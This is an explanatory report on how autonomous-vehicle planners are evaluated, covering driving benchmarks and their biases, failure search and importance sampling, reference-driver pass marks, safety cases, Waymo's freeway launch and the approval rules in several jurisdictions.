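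### Why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree

An open-loop test usually scores a planner on how closely it matches what the recorded driver did. If the driver changed lanes and the planner would have stayed in its lane, the two trajectories end 3.5 metres apart and the planner scores badly, even though both were safe. A planner that makes small steering errors can still score well, because the errors add up only when it controls the car.

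*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The paper's rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, follows the centre line of its lane. It combines five speeds with three sideways offsets, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories for four seconds, assuming that other road users will keep their speed and direction, and picks the best. If the chosen trajectory would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

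Each planner drove 1,118 short scenarios, known as Val14. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Recorded human driver | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

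PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of these planners, although it received no information about other road users. Its only inputs were the lane's centre line and the car's own motion. A planner can use these inputs to predict roughly where a human driver went, but it needs more information to drive.

Dauner and colleagues then combined their two planners, using the learned one to adjust only the part of each plan more than two seconds ahead. The simulated car's controller never used that part, so the car drove exactly as before, but the open-loop score rose from 42 to 84. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which counted both kinds of score.

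The benchmark somewhat favoured the rule-based planner, which ranked its candidate plans with a function very close to the official score. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), nuPlan's own paper, also notes that the reactive traffic follows a driver model like the one used by the simplest rule-based planner, which may favour such planners.

### The main benchmarks in 2026

Learned planners have since overtaken PDM-Closed. These are scores on nuPlan with reacting traffic:

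| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Frenet lattice | Rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 89.2 |

The first three rows come from Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and the last from *DriveZero* (2026).

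Val14 consists mainly of basic driving, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. Test14-hard's creators selected the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst, which biases the benchmark. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a score of 80.5 for a rule-based planner that can. Many of the "hard" cases were therefore hard only for a car that had to stay in its lane. A successor, interPlan, adds 80 hand-designed scenarios in which the car has to deal with other road users.

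#### NAVSIM

nuPlan gives planners a perfect list of surrounding objects. NAVSIM gives them sensor data instead, then simulates a single four-second plan while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Its original score is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the road, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision and C for comfort. A plan with 85% progress and full marks for everything else scores 94%. A plan that hits another vehicle through its own fault scores zero.

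In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 94.8 out of 100 for a learned planner called DrivoR, the same as for the recorded human drivers. Equal scores do not show that DrivoR drives as well as a person, because the scoring formula omits many aspects of driving. When Zhu and colleagues shifted plans sideways so that the car travelled an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, the score changed by 0.002 points. One planner gained 4 points after reinforcement learning aimed at this score, but it drove in the correct direction less often.

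NAVSIM's second version includes driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping in its score. It also has a harder test, navhard. According to *TerraTransfer++* (2026), this test scores the planner in each original scene, then again from altered starting positions with artificially rendered images. The planner in *EponaX* (2026) scores 91.8 on the ordinary second-version test but 48.3 on navhard, the best navhard result in that paper's comparison. Its lane-keeping score falls from 98 in the original scenes to 51 in the altered ones, as one would expect of a model that has rarely had to recover from being off course.

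#### Bench2Drive and its successors

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the simulator CARLA, with 220 short routes covering 44 types of scenario. *BLUE* (2026) lists the five skills Bench2Drive measures: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results, in which the best driving score was 89 out of 100. The planner with that score completed 70% of routes without a violation, so its other routes must have averaged about 64 points. A car that finishes a route but hits another vehicle gets 60. A planner can therefore score 89 while committing a violation on nearly one route in three.

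Wang and colleagues also tested whether NAVSIM predicts the Bench2Drive ranking. The rank correlation across eight planners was 0.90, where 1 means identical order. They found no significant correlation among seven planners for the older measure, distance from the recorded trajectory. NAVSIM is clearly the better predictor, though eight planners is a small sample. One planner with the best collision record in NAVSIM ranked third there but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used leaves slow driving out of the main score.

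*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still. The benchmark's routes are also short. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that on a CARLA test with long routes, earlier planners trained by imitation failed every route, and that reinforcement learning improved the results considerably. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), motorway cut-ins were among the easier scenarios, while junctions without signals remained difficult for most planners.

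A planner may do well on these tests because it trained on the same scenarios. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs each of 100 familiar routes with one that differs in a single respect, such as an animal crossing instead of a pedestrian. On the changed routes, the success rates of seven learned planners fell by an average of 22.8%. A rule-based planner's rate fell by only 1.8%, but the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so this result does not show how well rule-based planners handle unexpected situations.

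Newer benchmarks are also designed to separate planning faults from perception faults. HUGSIM renders photorealistic scenes from real drives and lets the car move through them. Look kept the perception software of a learned system, UniAD, and replaced only its planner. Nine of 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's own. In 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car, the best replacement completed the route with the same perception software, so better planning could have prevented those crashes.

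Another benchmark, WOD-E2E, compares a plan with three trajectories that people have rated from 0 to 10, instead of with a single correct trajectory (*SimWAM*, 2026).

### Searching for failures

A benchmark runs a fixed list of scenarios, and a good planner passes most of them. A search method instead uses each result to choose the next scenario, so more of its runs test situations where the planner comes close to failing.

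Adaptive stress testing, first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches for the most likely way to make a system fail. At each step, a program chooses small disturbances, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misjudging a distance. It receives a large reward for causing a crash and a penalty for each improbable choice. If one crash requires three independent lapses, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and another requires a single event with a probability of 1 in a million, the program should choose the three lapses, because their combined probability is 1 in 8,000.

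This gives engineers an example to fix, but not a crash rate. The search can also waste time on crashes that no driver could avoid, especially if all road users can attack the car at once. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains hostile traffic for nuPlan, allows at most two hostile road users at a time.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the results for that change. Suppose 1 cut-in in 10,000 is dangerous, and the planner crashes in 5% of those and in no others. The crash rate is then five per million cut-ins. Without importance sampling, it would take 19.2 million runs to observe 96 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

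Suppose the simulator makes half of all cut-ins dangerous. Each dangerous run gets a weight equal to its natural probability divided by its probability in the test, 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 4,000 runs, about 2,000 are dangerous and 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 4,000, or five crashes per million cut-ins, which is correct and takes about 5,000 times fewer runs than testing at the natural rate.

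The saving depends on knowing which cut-ins are dangerous. Suppose the planner also fails in 1 ordinary cut-in in 100,000, perhaps because it misjudges trailers. The true rate is then about 15 per million. But the 2,000 ordinary runs have only a 2% chance of including such a failure, so the estimate will usually be five per million, which misses two thirds of the risk. In the other 2% of tests, a single crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to roughly 500 per million. The estimates match the true rate only when averaged over many tests.

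In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to choose which vehicles in a simulation should drive dangerously and when. Nearly all moments in traffic are uneventful, so the training signal gets lost. They therefore removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They used the resulting traffic to test a real car, which drove on physical test tracks while receiving data about the simulated vehicles.

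They reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than driving in simulated natural traffic. A speed-up of 1,000 would cut the 294 million miles from the basic fatality calculation to 294,000. However, the speed-up applies to estimating the simulator's crash rate, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

### Pass marks from a model driver

Some crashes in tests are unavoidable, so a crash does not always mean that the planner failed. One way to set the pass mark is to compare the planner with a model of a good human driver in the same situation.

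Under UN Regulation 157, an automated car should avoid any crash that a "careful and competent" driver would avoid. When another car cuts in, this driver notices it once it has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of about 7.6 metres per second squared.

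In the motorway example, the gap shrinks by 15.3 metres before the model driver brakes and by another 9.5 metres during braking. The driver therefore avoids a crash if the gap starts at 24.8 metres or more, and only just avoids one in the 25-metre run. The cut-in formula in the regulation's main text starts its 0.35-second delay when the other car's tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. Under this formula, which is slightly stricter here, a crash is acceptable only if the gap is below about 23 metres.

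A regulator using either standard would treat some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, including a crash by planner A at 17 metres. At that distance, planner A would have to brake at 8.3 metres per second squared and could easily crash, while planner B would need only 5. Because software like planner B can do better than a human reaction time permits, matching a human driver is only a minimum requirement.

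#### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo researchers Scanlon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then reran the moments before each crash with a simulated Waymo car in place of one of the vehicles. When the Waymo car replaced the road user who started the conflict, it avoided all 52 crashes, which is not very surprising because it doesn't speed or run red lights. When it replaced the other party, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes and made another 10% less severe.

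In 2022, Waymo added a reference driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. This driver's response time depends on how quickly evidence of a conflict builds up. The reference driver prevented 62.5% of reconstructed crashes that someone else had started and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. Out of 16 such crashes, for example, the software would prevent 12 and the reference driver 10.

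This is a demanding comparison because few people are always attentive. But the company wrote both the driving software and the model driver, and the simulation assumes that the other party would have behaved the same way around a different car. Reconstructed human crashes are also unlikely to reveal errors that humans rarely make. They probably would not have revealed that a change in prediction could make the car drive past a stopped school bus.

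### The behavioural safety assessment of October 2026

Liu and colleagues combine graded scenarios and importance sampling in a test that outsiders can run without access to a car's software. Its first part, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving exam with 14 tasks. In the second, the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives around a simulated town and testers estimate its crash rate.

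They tested Autoware on 783 cases, with three runs of each. A single collision in any run meant failing the task. Autoware passed six tasks and failed eight. The table includes ten of them:

| Task | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Follow the car ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a marked crossing | 50 | 0% | Pass |
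| Traffic light turns yellow | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |

The test supplied Autoware with the exact positions of other road users, so poor perception cannot explain these results. In all eight collisions that occurred while Autoware was entering the roundabout, it reacted promptly but braked at less than 3 metres per second squared when it needed at least 3.4. In most of the collisions where another car entered in front of it, Autoware hardly braked. In six runs, it reached the merging point first and then slowed sharply, and the entering car hit it from behind.

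The difficulty grades predicted some failures poorly. For pedestrians away from a crossing, 73% of high-risk runs ended in a collision, compared with 78% of low-risk ones. The grade measures how hard a car has to brake, and Autoware usually braked too late or too gently even when little braking would have been enough. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path.

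Passing a test can also be misleading. Autoware passed the cut-in test at about 30 km/h, but it braked at around 2 metres per second squared whatever the situation required. At the closing speed in the motorway example, braking at that rate needs a gap of 25 metres.

#### The simulated town

The second part used a digital copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, which has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts. Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware had an estimated three crashes per thousand miles, compared with about three per million miles for human drivers. The simulated rate includes contacts at under 5 mph, many of which probably never appear in human crash records, but these cannot explain a thousandfold difference.

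Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems. They chose it mainly to demonstrate the method. The result can't be used to estimate the crash rate of a Waymo or a Tesla.

One commercial product, a Tesla Model 3 with FSD version 12.5.5 from 2024, was tested on the real track. It passed all ten cases at about 20 mph, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child stepping into the road. Even if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

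### Simulated road users who behave unrealistically

Traffic replayed from a recording cannot respond to the car being tested. If the car slows for an object it is unsure about where the recorded driver did not, the vehicle behind may drive into it. NAVSIM's score counts only at-fault collisions, so it may leave out this collision both when it is a harmless simulator error and when the false braking would cause a real crash.

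Simulated traffic that reacts too well hides a different fault, which is that the planner relies on other drivers to brake. Suppose a planner forces its way into a roundabout once in every 100 entries. It causes one crash per 100,000 entries if 999 out of 1,000 simulated drivers brake in time, but 20 if only 980 out of 1,000 real drivers do. Developers who tune the planner in that simulator will see shorter waiting times and almost no crashes.

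Liu and colleagues give each simulated driver a small probability, at each moment, of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjust these probabilities until the simulated crashes resemble Michigan's records, and end up with 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in reality. This tuning makes the match less impressive. The match also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may respond differently to a driverless car that stops for no obvious reason.

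Errors in the driver model carry over into importance sampling. If the model gives a dangerous swerve a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in 10,000, crashes involving that swerve get a hundredth of the weight they should have.

Testers who are unsure how other drivers will behave can vary that behaviour in simulation. Li, Temmen and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity*, trained a scenario generator on recordings of one German roundabout. A single number between 0 and 1 sets how much an entering car yields to circulating traffic, without changing its route. Testers could lower that number step by step to find the point at which a planner fails. They would still need recordings from other roundabouts to find out how common it is for drivers to yield that little.

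### Situations nobody thought to include

Driving in the simulated town exposed faults that no scenario had targeted. Autoware got stuck at the roundabout. It also stopped at a green light because its prediction software did not account for traffic lights and predicted that a driver facing a red light would keep going. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

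Such a simulation can produce new combinations, but only of things its programmers included, so a model without police vehicles will never generate a rolling police block. The search program has the same limit because it can select only from a predefined list of disturbances.

Engineers can partly compensate by testing general abilities instead of particular objects. A planner doesn't need to identify a pile of hay bales to avoid driving into it. Gerstenecker and colleagues blocked the whole road with hay bales, vans or lorries, and the strongest learned planners often failed to stop. One of them detected a vehicle in the way but still planned to drive at full speed. In another test, the researchers put a wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it. None of the four strongest learned planners passed, including the one with lidar, which could have measured the distance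 to the wall.

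## The decision to release a car on a new kind of road

Road miles and scenario tests both leave gaps, so a developer that wants to add motorways to a car's ODD has to decide whether incomplete evidence is good enough. Developers usually set out their reasoning in a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, defines this as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

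### A short safety case for motorways

Suppose a developer wants to add motorways with limits of up to 70 mph to the ODD of a city robotaxi. The main claim is that the car will not create an unreasonable risk there. The developer has to define "unreasonable" first, for instance as more injury crashes per mile than human drivers have on the same motorways, or any known situation in which the car does much worse than they do. The main claim then splits into smaller ones. Four of them, with invented figures, might look like this:

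| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops for a stationary vehicle | It detects the vehicle well before it has to brake | Detection at 150 m or more in 2,990 of 3,000 approaches; it needs 97 m on a dry road | Ten late detections; on a slippery road it needs 179 m, so it must recognise the surface and slow down |
| It merges without making others brake hard | It accepts only gaps that leave the driver behind enough room | 4,000 merges with a trained specialist at the wheel | The specialist took over in 60 of them |
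| It stays out of closed lanes | It recognises cones, signs and crews, and ranks the closure above progress | No entries at 80 real closures and 2,000 simulated ones | Layouts that nobody recorded or simulated |
| It reaches a safe place after a fault | Backup equipment lets it leave the motorway | 300 deliberate faults on a test track | Two faults at once, or a stretch with no shoulder |

The decision depends mainly on the last column. Eighty closures without an entry show, with 95% confidence, only that the car enters fewer than 3.7% of closures. If the fleet meets 100 closures a night, it could still enter nearly four of them every night. The 2,000 simulated closures reduce this uncertainty only as far as they resemble real ones.

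The developer can collect more evidence, improve the car or narrow the claim. It could narrow the claim by keeping the cars off motorways at night, when crews close the most lanes, or by starting with a few cars that together meet two closures a night. Narrowing the claim is usually quickest, but someone then has to decide when to widen it again.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

A car can drive between cones because it doesn't recognise the layout, even when none of its parts are broken. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers such hazards under the name "safety of the intended functionality". An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor.

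ISO 21448 classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun behind a row of cones, that turn a weakness in the design into a danger. They improve the system or restrict where it drives, then test whether that worked. They also have to search for hazards that nobody has thought of, for instance by driving on varied roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the standard, developers set and justify their own target for that risk.

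UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised reliance on good averages, was its main author. Developers have to address the relevant topics from the standard's long lists and justify leaving out others. The standard also requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team, though that person may work for the same company.

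One of its most useful requirements is that the developer choose measurements that would show, after release, if a claim is false. For the closed-lane claim, this could be the number of entries into a closed lane per 1,000 closures. If the safety case assumed no more than one and the fleet records three, the claim has failed and the developer has to revisit the argument, even if nobody was hurt.

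Neither standard contains a driving test with a pass mark. Such tests work well for narrow tasks, such as automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits these cars to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid colliding with anything in or crossing their path. Testers place the smallest object the car should detect in eight kinds of position, including behind a bend and at the bottom of a ramp. These positions cover much of what can happen in a car park, but little of what can happen on a motorway.

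A safety case can cover anything its writers think of, but two competent assessors can read the same one and disagree about whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### How Waymo prepared its freeway service

Waymo gathered evidence on freeway driving in stages. By January 2024 it had driven millions of freeway miles in cars and heavy lorries with a specialist on board, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024). It then began driverless freeway trips for its employees in Phoenix. Axios' *Waymo to begin offering freeway rides in self-driving cars* (2025) reports that employees and their guests rode on freeways for more than a year before the public could.

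Waymo used closed courses and simulation to test events too rare or dangerous to wait for on public roads. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* gives the examples of complex merges and lane splitting, in which motorcyclists ride between lanes of traffic. On 12 November 2025, Waymo opened its driverless freeway service to some paying riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and said it would add more over time.

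In California, releasing a self-driving car on a new kind of road needed two approvals. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the DMV judges whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, while the commission reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. When San Diego's transit agency objected in 2026 that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, the commission's staff replied that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV.

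The DMV had approved an ODD that included freeways by March 2025, according to a later Waymo filing. The commission approved the matching passenger plan that May. Waymo therefore had permission about six months before it opened freeway rides to the public, and it chose the launch date itself.

Waymo published little about how it decided to release its cars on freeways. *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cites "millions of miles" on freeways, comprehensive testing and extensive operational preparation, but gives no crash rate, count of interventions or pass mark. Waymo says a formal safety review precedes deployment and that it has published the acceptance criteria. Outsiders can use those criteria to judge the method, but they would also need the results to judge the freeway release.

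### What those stages could and could not catch

A closed course is the best place to test whether a car can brake, swerve and cope with a failed sensor at 70 mph. Trips with specialists expose common faults, such as hesitant merging, but when a specialist takes over, no one sees what the car would have done next. Driverless employee trips have no specialist to take over, so they can show, for example, whether the car manages to leave the freeway before pulling over. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that Waymo intends its cars to do this.

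Rare problems can pass through every stage. Suppose the tests cover 3 million freeway miles, and the public service then covers 1 million a week:

| Problem arises once in | Chance of meeting it in testing | Expected cases in the first year of service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 95% | 52 |
| 10 million miles | 26% | 5 |
| 100 million miles | 3% | 0.5 |

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered lane closures in 2026. Roadworks are common on freeways, so rarity is a weaker excuse for not catching this problem in testing. But tests can miss common hazards too, because a car that enters 2% of closures has a 36% chance of getting through 50 in a row without a mistake. Tests are more likely to miss the fault if the trips avoid the hours when crews are working. Staged testing also cannot reveal a fault that a later software update introduces, as happened with the school buses.

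### Who has to approve the car

The main legal systems differ in whether anyone outside the company checks the driving system before release:

| Place | Check before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None for driving behaviour | Companies certify their own vehicles; NHTSA can investigate and require recalls |
| California | DMV permit, plus the commission's approval for paid rides | DMV rules approved in April 2026 require a safety case |
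| European Union | Type approval by a national authority | In force, with a limit on numbers for most uses |
| Britain | Government authorisation | Parliament passed the main law in 2024, but it depends on further regulations |
| China | Government approval of models and pilot services | National rules build on the UN draft |
| UN Regulation 185 | Type approval that participating countries recognise | Not in force before late January 2027 |

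#### The United States

American vehicle standards assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For example, the brake standard sets stopping distances, but NHTSA treats whether the system brakes at the right moment as a separate question, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

A company needs an exemption from federal safety standards if its car lacks equipment they require. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that Zoox, whose robotaxi has no manual controls, obtained one in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A robotaxi with ordinary controls doesn't need this exemption, even if its planner is new.

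Self-certification also leaves room for dispute over which cars comply. According to Bode (2026), in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, NHTSA is investigating Tesla's Cybercab, which Tesla put into service in Austin without going through the exemption process that Zoox used.

NHTSA now wants to test driving behaviour as well. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish the new standards before President Trump's term ends.

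#### California

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a safety case that covers AI safety, cybersecurity, operations, and hazards that arise with or without a malfunction. For a first deployment permit, a company must drive 50,000 test miles in an ordinary car, or a total of 1 million in a heavy lorry, half of them under a driverless testing permit. To extend a car's permit to new conditions, the company must update the safety case and drive another 25,000 miles.

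Those 25,000 miles can expose basic faults but provide little evidence about crash rates. Human drivers have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 44% chance of driving that far without one. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case. It may consult outside experts on the safety case but does not have to.

These rules were not yet in force when Waymo first received approval to drive on freeways. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the rules' approval date as 28 April 2026, more than five months after Waymo's public freeway launch.

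#### Europe, Britain and China

In the EU, a national authority or its technical service assesses the driving system before the manufacturer can sell or register the vehicle. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to register up to 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The Commission's March 2026 regulation lifted that limit only for valet parking, so the limit still applies to robotaxis on motorways.

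Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Gardner wrote in *UN automated driving regulation* (July 2026) that the government still had to develop secondary legislation on approval, operator licensing and monitoring. The Act alone therefore does not yet provide a complete process for bringing a self-driving car to market.

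In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two level 3 car models, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for expressways at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. A Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January 2026 that China's regulation followed the UN draft but added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

#### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two related texts on automated driving systems. Both require an audited safety management system, a safety case, several kinds of testing, and monitoring after release. Japan's delegate explained that the texts rely on these requirements more than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs.

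One text, Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new framework was expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 could not take effect that soon. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and they then had six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

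The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, which also covers countries without type approval, such as the United States. The American delegation voted for it, but it has no legal force there unless NHTSA writes it into domestic rules. In September, specialists were still drafting guidance on what evidence the two texts require, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

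### The dispute over independent review

Companies that oppose outside approval argue that their own engineers understand the system best, that software changes faster than an agency can review it, and that delay keeps people in more dangerous human-driven cars. NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary review programme, in June 2026, partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would join. Safety advocates had criticised the programme because it would miss the companies that stayed out.

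But the industry accepts some permit systems. Jeff Farrah, who heads its trade association, welcomed California's new rules as a "clear, workable path", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objects that companies would not have to submit it routinely, Smart Cities Dive reports. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) argues that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". The bill advanced in the House by 12 votes to 11 in February, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars,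 overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). It was still pending at midyear.

Koopman has long argued that developers should follow their own industry's safety standards and let independent assessors check that they do. A team that has worked towards a launch for years may find it hard to judge its remaining doubts fairly.

Independent review of a safety case helps only if the reviewers have the time, expertise and authority to reject a weak argument. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had recently been completed, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An outside company had acted as independent adviser and failed to stop the flawed case.

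Whether delaying a release prevents injuries depends on how safe the car is. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, and a new fleet would cover 5 million miles during a six-month review. The delay would result in 2.5 more injury crashes if the car's crash rate is half the human rate, and five fewer if it is double. On these figures, immediate release is the better choice only if the developer is more than two-thirds sure that the car is safer than human drivers, which is what the review is supposed to test.

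The companies' point about fast-changing software is strong for routine updates, which may arrive every few weeks, but much weaker for a new kind of road. Waymo took 22 months to go from its first driverless employee trips on freeways to public rides, so outside experts could have examined its safety case during testing without necessarily delaying the launch. The experts would have had good reason to ask about lane closures, though they might have accepted the same evidence that Waymo did.

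The DMV is now asking about lane closures before it lifts its freeway restriction, as Potter reports.
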